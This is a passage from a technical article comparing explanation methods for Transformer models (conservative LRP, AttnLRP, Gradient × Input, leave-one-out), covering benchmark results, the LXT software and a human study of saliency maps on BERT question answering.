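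Ali and colleagues timed the method on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. An explanation took 0.012 seconds on average, compared with 0.014 with only the attention edit and 0.017 for plain Gradient × Input. The method is faster because the software no longer computes gradients for the detached parts. The prediction took 0.024 seconds, so the explanation times evidently leave out the forward pass. Integrated gradients takes more computation because it needs a gradient at every step along its path, and Achtibat and colleagues used 20 steps.

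### The sum check

Conservation makes the code easy to check, because the relevance of all the tokens should add up to roughly the score in step 3. The sum has to include every token, even the markers that readers never see, and it has to be calculated before any rescaling or trimming.

Ali and colleagues ran this comparison on two models, one for SST-2 and one that recognises handwritten digits from image patches. They plotted each example's output score against its total relevance. With conservative LRP, the points lie close to the diagonal. With Gradient × Input, they lie far from it, and for the digits the totals are almost anticorrelated with the scores. Three attention-based methods also failed the check on SST-2, but that matters less because they aren't designed to divide up the output score.

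The size of the mismatch helps to locate a bug:

| Mistake | How it shows |
|---|---|
| LayerNorm divisor not detached | total near zero in BERT-type models, whatever the score |
| Attention weights not detached | total too high on some inputs, too low or of the wrong sign on others |
| Dropout left on (random switching-off of neurons, meant for training) | score and map change from one run to the next |
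| Position information left out of E | a gap in models that add position embeddings |
| Wrong output chosen as target | totals match, but the map explains a different answer |

The problem in the last row is the dangerous one because the sum check can't detect it. The problem in the fourth row is easy to run into. BERT and GPT-2 add to each word's embedding a second list of numbers that encodes its position, and Ali and colleagues counted both. The code in *Quickstart*, a tutorial for the LXT software library from AttnLRP's developers, multiplies the gradient by the word embedding alone. It is reasonable to leave positions out of the display, since they aren't words, but the sum check has to include their share of the relevance.

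### What still leaks

Ali and colleagues attribute the remaining gaps to biases, which absorb some of the relevance. Because biases can be negative, the total relevance of the inputs can be higher or lower than the output score.

Measuring how much relevance leaks into the biases requires gradients for the biases as well as the inputs, including the gradient for the shift in LayerNorm. Multiplying each bias by its gradient and adding up the products gives the biases' total share. If every other component conserves relevance, the input total and the bias total add up exactly to the score, as in a ReLU network. Any remaining gap comes from the activation functions or from an unpatched operation.

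BERT's feed-forward layers use an activation function called GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU. It multiplies its input x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The 2022 method leaves activation functions to the Gradient × Input rule, which multiplies relevance by the input times the slope, divided by the output. At an input of 1, GELU's output is 0.841 and its slope 1.083, so the factor is

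1 × 1.083 / 0.841 ≈ 1.29

and relevance grows by about 29%. This is close to the worst case for positive inputs. At 2 the growth is 11%, and at 3 it is about 1%. Negative inputs behave more strangely. Below roughly −0.75 the slope of GELU is negative, so the relevance changes sign on its way down. At −1 the factor is −0.53. The outputs there are small, which limits the damage, but a supporting contribution can still turn into an opposing one.

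Detaching Φ(x) fixes this by making GELU another product with a constant multiplier. Relevance then passes through unchanged, which Achtibat and colleagues call the identity rule. Two programs described as conservative LRP can differ in whether they detach Φ(x), so their maps may differ too.

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) write in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* that BERT uses tanh as an activation function, and they give this and the biases as the reason LRP and Gradient × Input are not equivalent for it. The claim about tanh is mostly wrong, because tanh occurs in a small layer that BERT classifiers put on top of the first token, and question-answering versions like theirs normally omit that layer. Their conclusion still holds, because GELU, which BERT uses elsewhere, is also curved. But an estimate of the leak based on tanh would get its direction wrong, because tanh shrinks relevance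 under the Gradient × Input rule, by about 45% at an input of 1.

Newer language models have a larger conservation error that the two edits don't fix. The feed-forward layers in Llama models multiply two signals computed from the same input, so relevance roughly doubles there unless the multiplication has its own rule. According to LXT's documentation, a programmer has to replace every operation whose gradient doesn't already amount to a relevance rule.

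### Software in 2026

LXT's package page, *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers*, lists support for BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2 and vision Transformers. It also includes a warning that relevance for Qwen 3 is skewed toward the first token. LXT computes AttnLRP by default. Conservative LRP requires a separate setting, `cp_LRP`, which the tutorial demonstrates for GPT-2. A user who forgets this setting will still get a presentable map, but it will show AttnLRP relevance instead of conservative LRP relevance.

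LXT 2.1 lists PyTorch 2.6.0 and Transformers 4.52.4 as its tested versions. Both date from the first half of 2025, so the sum check is worth running first on a newer installation. The licence is also worth checking, because the LXT page lists it as BSD-3, which normally permits commercial use, but also describes LRP as a patented technology that is free only for personal and scientific purposes.

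A second library, autolrp, has a preset for the 2022 attention rule. It works on the record of operations that PyTorch keeps for computing gradients, without rewriting the model's code. Its examples include a BERT sentiment classifier. Ali and colleagues also published their own code, which Pafla and colleagues used.

### Which output to explain

The study by Pafla and colleagues is a good example because they had to turn relevance scores into something ordinary participants could use. They used BERT-large, a model with around 335 million parameters, to answer questions from SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Each SQuAD question comes with a passage that contains the answer. BERT extracts the answer by giving every token one score for being the start and another for being the end, then selecting the text from the highest-scoring start token to the highest-scoring end token.

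There are therefore two scores to explain. Pafla and colleagues computed a map for each and averaged them so that participants would see a single display. The average is also a valid map, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, and its total should match the average of the two scores. But averaging hides differences between the two maps. For example, a word that contributes 4 to the start score and −4 to the end score gets 0, so it doesn't show up in the averaged map.

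Pafla and colleagues explained the start and end of the answer that the model predicted. According to them, Ali and colleagues had explained the true label instead. The two differ only when the model is wrong, and then a map for the true label explains the score of an answer the model didn't give. Pafla and colleagues object that using the true label biases an evaluation toward correct answers, and that a deployed system usually has no true label. The predicted label is the right target for anyone who wants to judge the model's answer. A programmer who uses the true label by accident will notice no difference on correct answers, but on wrong ones the highlights will gather around text the model didn't choose.

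The LXT tutorial includes a saliency map of a wrong prediction. A BERT model trained to judge grammar classified a sentence containing "they has" as acceptable. In the map for "acceptable", "has" got a negative score, meaning that it counted against the verdict. A reader could have spotted the mistake from this score if the display showed negative scores, but this is a single example chosen for a tutorial.

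It is sometimes better to map the difference between two outputs than a single output. Suppose a review gets 5 for "positive" and 3 for "negative", and one word contributes 2 to each. A map of the positive score shows that word as support for "positive", even though it raises both scores equally. In a map of the difference, the word scores 0, and the scores across the whole map should add up to 2.

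Ali and colleagues used differences to look for bias in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained to classify film reviews. They explained its positive score minus its negative score and ranked the names in the reviews by relevance. They found no consistent difference between male and female names. But common Western male names such as "lee" and "barry" pushed hardest toward a positive verdict, while "chan" was among the names that pushed hardest toward a negative one. The method can separate a name's contribution from those of the words around it, which a simple count of names in good and bad reviews can't do. (It can't show why the model treats the name this way.)

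With GPT-2, there is another reason to explain a difference between scores. Most of its raw scores are negative, though adding a constant to all of them wouldn't change its predictions. If the winning word scores −30 and the others around −33, the winner's relevances have to add up to −30, so the map may show mostly opposition to the word that won. The LXT tutorial warns that colours can flip in this way, especially with short prompts. To fix this, it subtracts the average score of the whole vocabulary from the winner's, which would leave about 3 to explain in this example. The tutorial says no official benchmark supports this yet. As an alternative, it suggests conservative LRP without the subtraction, citing *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods*.

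### From token scores to highlighted words

BERT's tokens are often fragments of words, but readers want whole words. The obvious way to merge the fragments is to add their scores, which preserves the total. Other rules can change the ranking. If a word's three pieces score 2, 1 and 1, the word gets 4 by adding, 2 by taking the largest and 1.33 by averaging. A one-piece word that scores 1.5 would rank below it under the first two rules and above it under the third. Averaging therefore tends to lower the rank of long and unusual words, including many names, which are often what a question is about. Pafla and colleagues took their merging rule from earlier work by Ding and Koehn. It is easy to see when the fragments haven't been merged, because the display breaks words apart or colours only part of a word.

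A saliency map also needs a rule for punctuation. Pafla and colleagues averaged the score of each punctuation mark with that of the nearest word. Taken literally, this means that a word with a score of 4 drops to 2 if a full stop with a score of 0 follows it, but keeps its 4 in the middle of a sentence. Adding the scores would avoid this, although a full stop with a high score would then raise the score of the word next to it. Highlights that cluster at the ends of sentences are one sign of a problem.

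Models also insert markers, for example at the start of the text. In the Mount Everest passage discussed earlier, Achtibat and colleagues found that conservative LRP assigned high relevance to the start marker and to words with no bearing on the answer, such as "attracts". A large score on a marker can make all the other words look faint. The LXT tutorial divides every score by the largest absolute score, so if the marker has 10 and the most important word has 2, that word appears at a fifth of full strength. Dropping the markers after the sum check but before setting the colour scale fixes this. Rescaling also means that colours can't be compared between maps, since the strongest word in every map gets full colour whether it contributed 8 or 0.08.

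Ali and colleagues display signed scores, with red for words that support the output, blue for words that count against it and stronger colour for larger amounts. Absolute scores would show both kinds in the same colour, so in the grammar example "has" would look like a reason to accept the sentence. A programmer can also mistakenly take absolute values before summing over the embedding dimensions, so that entries of 5 and −4 give the token a score of 9 instead of 1. The resulting map has no negative words, and its total far exceeds the output score.

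Pafla and colleagues showed only the 15 highest-scoring words, roughly as many as people had marked when asked to highlight the evidence. Their passages had 125 to 175 words, so each map showed about one word in ten. This kind of cut-off makes a map much easier to read, but it can also mislead readers. Every map shows 15 words, even if two of them carry nearly all the relevance or the sixteenth scores almost the same as the fifteenth. If the program ranks by signed score, words that counted against the answer can appear only if fewer than 15 words scored positively. If it ranks by absolute score, those words can be among the top 15, but they look like support for the answer when every word is highlighted in the same colour.

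For images, the program adds up the products over the colour channels of each pixel, or over each patch, and noise becomes the main obstacle. The LXT tutorial deals with this noise by applying an extra rule to linear layers. This gamma rule strengthens contributions that have the same sign as the neuron's sum. The neuron from the first section has contributions of 6 and −1 and a relevance of 5. With gamma set to 1, the first contribution counts double, and the relevances become 12/11 × 5 and −1/11 × 5, or about 5.45 and −0.45. With gamma at 100, they are about 5.01 and −0.01. Raising gamma therefore moves the negative relevance closer to zero while the total stays at 5.

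The tutorial then draws 15 maps of one photograph with different gamma values and leaves the user to compare them by eye. This is a poor way to choose because it favours the map that looks most plausible, and a tidy map may have lost the negative evidence that a sceptical viewer would want.

### A wrong answer about Genghis Khan

One question in the 2024 study was which title Genghis Khan received posthumously. According to the passage, it was "Khagan", which his son Ögedei took for himself and extended to his dead father. The same sentence adds in brackets that Genghis would also be posthumously declared the founder of the Yuan dynasty. BERT answered "founder of the Yuan dynasty".

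The conservative LRP map for this answer highlighted words just before it, including "father (as he was also" and "posthumously declared". One possible explanation is that the model used the wrong occurrence of "posthumously", which is in the question and appears twice in the passage. If so, the map would accurately reflect the model's bad reasoning, but nothing in the highlighting shows that the reasoning is bad. To see the error, a reader has to notice that being a founder isn't a title, or find "Khagan" at the start of the sentence.

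The map covered only the passage, so a reader couldn't see how much relevance fell on the question. A high score for "posthumously" there would have supported the story. A map of the difference between the start scores of "founder" and "Khagan" would have shown which words made the model favor one over the other. Someone would first have to think of "Khagan" as the alternative, although a program could automatically offer the model's second choice.

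One way to test this explanation is to replace words with blanks. If "posthumously" led the model to the bracketed clause, replacing that word should lower the start score for "founder", and replacing a word unmarked on the map should change the score much less.

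## Testing whether the map is faithful to the model

The check suggested for the Genghis Khan answer, blanking out a word and watching the score, is also the usual way to test a whole saliency method. A program repeats it over many inputs and measures how well the relevance scores predict the model's response. Ali and colleagues ran two such perturbation tests in 2022. The tests involved no human participants, so the results are evidence about faithfulness, not about whether a map helps anyone.

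### The two tests of 2022

The activation test starts from a sentence in which every token is a placeholder for an unknown word. It restores the original tokens one at a time, from most to least relevant, and records the probability the model gives the correct class after each step. If the map is good, the probability rises early. The score is the area under the probability curve, so higher is better.

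Suppose a model gives a three-word review a probability of 0.5 when all the words are blanked out and 0.95 when the review is complete. If the map ranks the decisive word first, restoring the words in ranked order might give probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, 0.92 and 0.95, for an area under the curve of about 0.85. If it ranks that word last, the probabilities might be 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.95, for an area of about 0.61.

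The pruning test starts from the complete sentence and replaces tokens with the placeholder, beginning with those whose relevance is closest to zero. Each step records the squared difference between the model's current raw score and its original one. The area under the curve of these differences should be small, because removing words with near-zero relevance should barely change the score. A word with strongly negative relevance is removed late in this test, whereas the activation test adds it last.

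Ali and colleagues used nine datasets. Seven are text: short film reviews (SST-2), long film reviews (IMDB), three sets of tweets, and two sets of dialogue (Meld-S and Semaine). The other two are handwritten digits divided into patches (MNIST) and 1,522 chemical compounds labelled by whether they inhibit a certain enzyme (BACE). For those two, the model was Graphormer, a Transformer for graphs, and the program added or removed graph nodes instead of words.

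Activation test (higher is better):

| Data | Random order | Gradient × Input | Attention rule only | LayerNorm rule only | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.664 | 0.847 | 0.855 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| IMDB | 0.673 | 0.920 | 0.911 | 0.935 | 0.939 |
| Tweets, emotion | 0.516 | 0.652 | 0.675 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Tweets, hate | 0.640 | 0.772 | 0.797 | 0.829 | 0.838 |
| Tweets, sentiment | 0.484 | 0.651 | 0.668 | 0.710 | 0.713 |
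| Meld-S | 0.460 | 0.591 | 0.594 | 0.632 | 0.635 |
| Semaine | 0.432 | 0.529 | 0.544 | 0.593 | 0.606 |
| MNIST | 0.324 | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.948 |
| BACE | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.645 | 0.702 | 0.707 |

Pruning test (lower is better, and only comparable within a row):

| Data | Random order | Gradient × Input | Attention rule only | LayerNorm rule only | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 3.97 | 2.10 | 2.02 | 1.78 | 1.56 |
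| IMDB | 2.16 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Tweets, emotion | 4.25 | 2.09 | 1.83 | 1.55 | 1.47 |
| Tweets, hate | 9.12 | 6.69 | 6.43 | 5.02 | 4.88 |
| Tweets, sentiment | 2.87 | 1.41 | 1.43 | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| Meld-S | 2.54 | 1.57 | 1.69 | 1.50 | 1.48 |
| Semaine | 1.92 | 1.43 | 1.38 | 1.13 | 1.08 |
| MNIST | 69.82 | 18.06 | 18.03 | 17.55 | 17.49 |
| BACE | 1.95 | 2.06 | 2.08 | 1.65 | 1.61 |

Most of the gain comes from the LayerNorm rule. On SST-2, the two rules together raise the activation score by 0.061, and the LayerNorm rule alone raises it by 0.060. Across the nine datasets, the LayerNorm rule accounts for 79% to 98% of the improvement in the activation test and 59% to 92% in the pruning test. This fits the theory, in which LayerNorm distorts the total far more than attention does.

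The attention rule alone gives mixed results. In the activation test it does slightly worse than plain Gradient × Input on IMDB (0.911 against 0.920) and on BACE, and in the pruning test it does worse on BACE, Meld-S and the sentiment tweets. Ali and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across all datasets, which is true of the two rules combined but not of the attention rule alone. Once the LayerNorm rule is in place, adding the attention rule improves all 18 results, usually by a tiny amount. The tables give no margins of error, so a difference of 0.001 means nothing by itself, but 18 small differences in the same direction are harder to put down to luck.

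Both tests use only the order of the scores. A map that gives the top word 90% of the relevance gets the same result as one that gives it 30%, if both rank the words alike. The tests therefore can't confirm that conservation lets a viewer read the scores on the output's scale, as it is supposed to. They do show that restoring conservation also improved the ranking.

### Broken sentences and true labels

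A review with one real word among twenty placeholders is very different from the reviews the model learned from. The model may respond to it differently than it would to a real sentence, so a map that is faithful for the real sentence can score badly. Much of the sentence is still missing in the part of the activation curve where the program moves from very relevant words to rather relevant ones, and Ali and colleagues say their rules helped especially there.

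Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that results depend on what replaces the missing tokens. Following newer work, they run the removal twice, starting once with the most relevant tokens and once with the least relevant, and measure the area between the two curves. If the replacements damage the model's output regardless of which tokens they replace, both curves fall together and the damage largely cancels. A random map scores about zero on this measure. This is an improvement, but the measure still counts damage that depends on which tokens are removed first as evidence about the map.

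A separate problem is that Ali and colleagues tracked the probability of the correct class even when the model had chosen the other one. Their SST-2 model classified 81.3% of test reviews correctly, so for nearly one review in five, the activation test measured support for an answer the model didn't give.

The size of the scores suggests that this mattered. When a two-class model is wrong, it gives the correct class a probability below 0.5, so the average over complete SST-2 reviews can be at most 0.813 × 1 + 0.187 × 0.5, or about 0.907. The activation score of 0.908 is higher, even though it averages over the whole curve, including the blank sentence at the start. If the test used the same reviews, the model must often have given the correct class a higher probability on partial sentences than on complete ones. This is expected, because the program adds supporting words first and opposing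 words last. But it means that a high score partly reflects how well a map finds words that favour a given class, regardless of the model's output for the full review.

People who use maps to catch a model's mistakes need the maps to be faithful when the model is wrong. The 2022 tables combine results for right and wrong predictions, so a method could do poorly on the wrong ones without the tables showing it.

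### Words that matter by steering attention

The main technical objection to conservative LRP is that it gives a word no relevance for directing the model's attention to other words. In the Mount Everest example, the model may need the "1922" in the question mainly to find the right height in the passage, but conservative LRP leaves that role out of the word's relevance score. Achtibat and colleagues argue that this omission makes the map less faithful. It also prevents researchers from using the method to study the queries and keys inside a model.

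AttnLRP, their own method, sends half the relevance through the softmax instead. With R(pᵢ) for the relevance that an attention weight pᵢ received, and qᵢ for its matching score, the softmax rule is

R(qᵢ) = qᵢ · (R(pᵢ) − pᵢ · Σₖ R(pₖ))

The bracket compares the relevance a weight received with its proportional share of the total. In the attention example with output 1.5, the weights are ¾ and ¼ and their relevances are 0.75 and 0. The first weight's proportional share is 0.56, so its surplus is 0.19. Multiplying that by the matching score of 1.10 gives the 0.21 that AttnLRP splits between key and query.

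This answers the objection only in part, because the rule relies on the slope of the softmax at the actual input. That slope is almost zero once one token has nearly all the attention, so AttnLRP can miss the query's influence on attention when that influence is strongest. Suppose a larger learned factor raises the first matching score in the example from 1.10 to 10. The first token then gets practically all the weight, and the output is about 2. AttnLRP gives the query a relevance of about 0.0002, but setting the query to zero would divide the attention evenly and halve the output to 1.

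### How AttnLRP compares

Achtibat and colleagues compared the two methods by the area between the removal curves, this time tracking the model's predicted output. They used Llama 2 7B to classify IMDB reviews and predict the next word in Wikipedia articles, and a vision Transformer (ViT-B-16) to classify ImageNet photographs.

| Model and task | Gradient × Input | Conservative LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
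| Llama 2 7B, IMDB reviews | 0.12 | 1.72 | 2.50 |
| Llama 2 7B, next word | 0.18 | 7.85 | 10.93 |
| ViT-B-16, ImageNet, basic rule in linear layers | 0.80 | 2.53 | not reported |
| ViT-B-16, ImageNet, gamma rule in linear layers | not applicable | 6.06 | 6.19 |

AttnLRP's lead on Llama 2 is much larger than the reported margins of error, which are between 0.02 and 0.14. Conservative LRP also fell behind an attention-based method on one task, next-word prediction. It scored 7.85, while Chefer and colleagues' method, which weights attention by its gradient, scored 9.79. In the 2022 tests, conservative LRP had beaten that method's counterpart on every dataset.

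For images, the treatment of the linear layers matters far more than the treatment of attention. Switching conservative LRP to the noise-reducing gamma rule raises its score from 2.53 to 6.06, and also propagating relevance through the softmax adds only 0.13. Crediting attention with the whole difference between plain conservative LRP and AttnLRP on a vision Transformer would therefore greatly overstate its effect.

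Part of AttnLRP's lead on Llama 2 may come from layers outside the attention heads. Achtibat and colleagues also tested plausibility on question answering by counting how often the most relevant token lay inside the correct answer. For Flan-T5-XL, conservative LRP scored 0.91 and AttnLRP scored 0.94. For Mixtral 8x7b, a model that routes each token to a few of its "expert" sub-networks, conservative LRP scored 0.50, below Gradient × Input at 0.56, while AttnLRP scored 0.96. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the large gap to the additional softmax functions in Mixtral's routing and to its feed-forward layers, which multiply signals together. Llama 2 also has such multiplying layers, and the 2022 rules for conservative LRP don't cover them. Any part of AttnLRP's lead that comes from these layers is not evidence against freezing the attention weights.

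### The same function, different scores

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* appeared as a reply in November 2025 at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language models. It showed that AttnLRP violates implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks computing the same function get the same explanation.

The proof needs only a product of three numbers, 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network first multiplies 2 by 3 and then multiplies the result by 4, AttnLRP's even split gives the 4 a relevance of 12 and the other two 6 each. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, the 2 receives 12 and the others receive 6. The function is the same and so is the output, but the most relevant input has changed. (A network that multiplied all three in one step would give 8 to each.)

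The paper tested whether this happens with real data using two small attention networks for MNIST digits. The networks had the same weights and no softmax, so the matrix multiplications could be done in either order. AttnLRP maps from the two networks had an average correlation of 0.79. An invariant method would get 1, as integrated gradients did.

How much this matters in practice is debatable. Ordinary Transformers have a softmax between the two multiplications, so nobody can regroup them, and everyone who runs AttnLRP on the same model with the same code gets the same map. Still, the result shows that an even split is partly a convention. The criticism also applies to conservative LRP. Plain Gradient × Input always satisfies invariance because equal functions have equal gradients, but detaching removes that guarantee because the scores then depend on which factor the programmer treats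 as constant.

### Leaving out one word at a time

The other half of the reply concerns leave-one-out scores. A word's leave-one-out score is the model's output with the word minus the output without it. This score measures a real effect and doesn't depend on how the network is written.

The attention example shows that relevance scores can differ from the effects of removing inputs. Removing the first token lowers the output by 1.5, removing the second raises it by 0.5, and setting the query to zero lowers it by 0.5, so the leave-one-out scores are 1.5, −0.5 and 0.5. Conservative LRP's scores of 1.5, 0 and 0 match the first but not the other two. AttnLRP's scores are 0.85, 0 and 0.10, so it assigns the query some relevance but understates the first token. In the product of three numbers, each factor has a leave-one-out score of 24, for a total of 72, so no method that shares out 24 could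 reproduce them. At best, relevance scores and leave-one-out scores can agree on which inputs matter more.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* measured the agreement between LRP and leave-one-out as a correlation, using 12-layer BERT models fine-tuned on SST and IMDB. It also reported the area between the two removal curves, the same kind of measure that AttnLRP's developers used.

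| Data and measure | Leave-one-out | AttnLRP | Conservative LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, correlation with leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| IMDB, correlation with leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| SST, area between removal curves | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| IMDB, area between removal curves | 3.14 | 6.36 | 6.75 |

On short reviews, conservative LRP correlates with leave-one-out scores far better than the other method does. On long reviews, the two methods are nearly tied, and neither correlates well. Integrated gradients passes the invariance test but had a correlation of about zero on both datasets, so passing that test doesn't guarantee agreement with leave-one-out scores.

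The paper attributes the problem to the softmax step and offers two explanations. One is that a softmax with equal inputs still produces positive weights, so relevance spreads evenly over inputs that did nothing. This doesn't fit AttnLRP's rule very well, because the rule multiplies by the matching score and so passes almost no relevance to a score near zero. The other is that the slope at the actual input is a poor guide to what happens when a whole word is removed. This second explanation is more convincing, and the example with a matching score of 10 shows how large the error can be.

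Mixing the two methods layer by layer supports the diagnosis on SST. Using the conservative rule in only the last six layers gave a correlation of 0.55, slightly above the 0.52 from using it in every layer, while using it in only the first six gave 0.29. The paper concludes that the softmax rule is most harmful in middle and late layers. The IMDB results fit this conclusion less clearly. Using the conservative rule in the first nine layers raised the correlation from 0.25 to 0.30, while using it in only the last two lowered it to 0.20.

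### Why the two comparisons disagree

Leave-one-out and cumulative removal can give different results for the same relevance map. Suppose a review calls a film both "superb" and "wonderful". Removing either word changes little because the other remains, so both have low leave-one-out scores. Removing both changes the model's prediction. A map that gives each word substantial credit can therefore do poorly on the leave-one-out test but well on cumulative removal.

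The table supports this. Leave-one-out scores are perfect by the first measure, by definition, but they rank words for cumulative removal worse than both LRP methods do, and much worse on IMDB. Long reviews contain more repetition, which is probably also why both correlations are so low there. Leave-one-out is therefore a good measure of the effect of removing a single word, but a poor choice of universal ground truth.

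This explains only some of the disagreement, because the results also conflict on the measure the two papers share. On IMDB reviews, AttnLRP had the larger area between the curves with Llama 2 (2.50 against 1.72), while conservative LRP had the larger area with BERT (6.75 against 6.36). *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* says that conservative LRP lags behind AttnLRP on removal tests, but its own IMDB figures show the opposite. The tests differed in some details. For instance, the BERT test removed IMDB tokens in blocks of 16. But the most likely cause seems to be the difference between the models, since Llama 2 has multiplying layers that BERT lacks.

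AttnLRP's lead of 0.04 with BERT on SST is too small to show which method is better. Changing the rule in the first layer alone moved the result from 0.79 to 0.98, so a gap of 0.04 could easily depend on details unrelated to the merits of either method.

### Position and grammar

Word order can also affect the output through attention. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier LRP methods for Transformers neglect the relevance of a token's position. In models like BERT, which add position embeddings, the remedy is to also count the relevance assigned to those embeddings.

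Llama models encode position differently, rotating each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. Position therefore affects the output only through the matching scores. Conservative LRP sends no relevance through those scores, so position gets exactly zero. Bakish and colleagues start from AttnLRP and collect the relevance that reaches these rotations in every layer. They note that their rules for such models work only with methods that send relevance through the attention weights, which excludes conservative LRP.

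Their most interesting result comes from ranking words by position relevance alone. In Llama models, all of this relevance passes through the queries and keys, the route that conservative LRP blocks. The ranking still gave an activation score of 0.771 on IMDB with Llama 2 7B, close to AttnLRP's 0.779. On multiple-choice questions with Llama 3 8B, it gave 0.374, slightly better than AttnLRP's 0.365. The query-key route evidently carries a good deal of information about which words matter, and this is the best empirical support for the objection to conservative LRP.

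The evidence for the complete method is weaker. The method raised the IMDB score from 0.779 to 0.796 and the multiple-choice score from 0.365 to 0.377. The IMDB gain depended on collecting positive position relevance separately in each layer. Without that step, the score fell to 0.759, below AttnLRP. The final map keeps only positive contributions, so it can't show evidence against an answer, and its scores no longer add up to the output. For images, the method did better than AttnLRP in tests that removed the least relevant patches first, but worse in half the comparisons that removed the most relevant first. Bakish and colleagues did not compare the method with conservative LRP.

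Researchers can use grammar to test maps on intact sentences. In "The report on the mistakes was late", the verb must agree with "report", not the nearer "mistakes". *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, also from 2025, used annotated examples of subject–verb agreement to compare LRP variants, ALTI-Logit and gradient methods on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3. A map does well if it highlights the words that determine the verb's form. The LXT tutorial's suggestion to use conservative LRP for GPT-2 is based on this comparison.

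The test's weak point is its assumption that the model uses the same words a grammarian would. A model could choose the right verb form for a bad reason, and a faithful map that showed this would score poorly. The assumption is safer for agreement than for most tasks, because the subject does determine the verb form. But the test still partly measures plausibility.

### Which method for which use

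For a BERT-style Transformer classifier, conservative LRP is clearly a better choice than plain Gradient × Input. It did better on all nine datasets in 2022, and AttnLRP's developers, who had no reason to favor it, found the same ordering in their removal tests on Llama 2 and the vision Transformer.

The evidence also favors conservative LRP for estimating the effect of single words in short texts, though it comes from only one dataset and one type of model. For a few sentences, computing leave-one-out scores is probably better than using relevance at all. This takes about half a second for a 20-token sentence, at the 0.024 seconds per prediction that Ali and colleagues measured. A fast approximation is useful for thousands of texts or for large models.

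AttnLRP has stronger evidence behind it for Llama-type models and for finding the set of words that jointly produce an output. Unlike the other method, it can also trace relevance into queries and keys. It has a small lead for vision Transformers, but using the gamma rule with a suitable gamma value matters far more there than which of the two methods is used.

The 2024 human experiment used BERT-large to answer questions about a passage, which falls between these cases. The use of BERT favours conservative LRP, or at least doesn't count against it. The question-answering task is less favourable, because the model has to use the question to find a place in the passage, and conservative LRP assigns no relevance for that kind of steering. The experiment's maps covered only the passage, so they would not have been affected by a missing score on a question word, but they would have been affected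 by a missing score on a passage word that helped the model find its answer.

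## The question-answering experiment with human participants

Pafla and colleagues tested conservative LRP maps with human participants in an experiment published at CHI 2024, a conference on human–computer interaction. Participants read a question, a short passage and an answer, and decided whether the answer was right. Those who saw a conservative LRP map decided correctly 72.5% of the time, compared with 79.2% for those who saw no map. The experiment was too small to show whether this gap was more than chance, but the results give no sign that the maps helped.

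### Forty people explain their answers

The researchers first collected explanations from people to compare with the machine's saliency maps. They recruited 40 participants through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers. Each person answered four SQuAD questions and explained each answer, either by highlighting the words in the passage that supported it or by writing a short justification. The survey chose the format at random. The participants produced 156 explanations, 74 highlighted and 82 written.

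BERT had answered half of the 40 questions in the pool wrongly. To find such questions, Pafla and colleagues ran the model on SQuAD's whole validation set of more than 10,000 questions and selected 364 where its answer shared no words with the reference answer. They then manually removed faulty questions and those with disputed reference answers or politically sensitive content. Wrong answers are therefore far more common in this study than in the model's ordinary output.

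The researchers manually checked the participants' own answers and found 88.5% correct. Two raters sorted the 82 written explanations. Sixty simply quoted or paraphrased the passage, often with a pointer to the sentence. In nine, participants defended a wrong answer that came from a misunderstanding. Seven were poor, and only six clarified something or ruled out a tempting alternative.

In a question about day-pupil fees at British private schools, one participant ruled out £27,000 by pointing out that it was the fee for boarders. The passage gives £21,000 for day pupils. A saliency map can colour both figures but can't express that contrast. Still, most people explained their answers by pointing at the text, which is roughly what a saliency map does, so the task was a fair test of the maps.

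### What the overlap figures measure

Pafla and colleagues next compared the highlights with the machine maps. Let xₙ be 1 if a person highlighted word n and 0 if not, and let yₙ be the machine's score for that word. Their overlap measure is

overlap = average of (1 − |xₙ − yₙ|) over the words the person highlighted

They left out the other words because people highlight only a few. In a long passage, a person and a machine would both treat hundreds of words as unimportant, and that agreement would raise the overlap.

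Every word counted has xₙ = 1, so if no machine score exceeds 1, the expression in brackets equals yₙ. The overlap is then the average machine score on the words people marked. An overlap of 21.55% means that this average was 0.2155, not that about a fifth of the highlighted words coincided.

| Map | Person and model both right or both wrong | One right, the other wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative LRP | 21.55% | 15.86% |
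| Integrated gradients | 23.68% | 20.82% |

Integrated gradients does slightly better, but the measure doesn't penalise high scores on words that people left unmarked. A map that gave every word a score of 1 would get 100%. The article also doesn't report a chance level. If the unmarked words had an average score of about 0.2 as well, the maps would have no particular relation to what people marked.

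The order reverses when only the highest-scoring words count, such as the top 15. For example, suppose a person marks four words. One map scores them 1, 0, 0 and 0, for an overlap of 25%. Another map scores each of them 0.3, for an overlap of 30%, but gives its top score of 1 to a word the person ignored. If we keep only the top word of each map, the first still has 25% and the second drops to 0. Integrated gradients may have its small lead because it also spreads its scores widely.

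The researchers limited each machine map to 15 words because the human average was 14.57, although the human counts varied widely (the standard deviation was 11.61 words). For conservative LRP, the overlap also grew little beyond the top 15. The researchers hoped the limit would make the maps more "human-like". It therefore favours plausibility, which is also what the overlap measures. Neither the limit nor the overlap indicates whether a map is faithful to BERT.

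When a person and the model give different answers, they should rely on different words, so a map that follows the model's answer should overlap less with the person's highlights. In the right-hand column, which covers these cases, the overlap is 5.7 points lower for conservative LRP and 2.9 points lower for integrated gradients. This counts slightly in favour of conservative LRP, though the two columns also cover different questions and answers.

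### Nine groups and eight answers each

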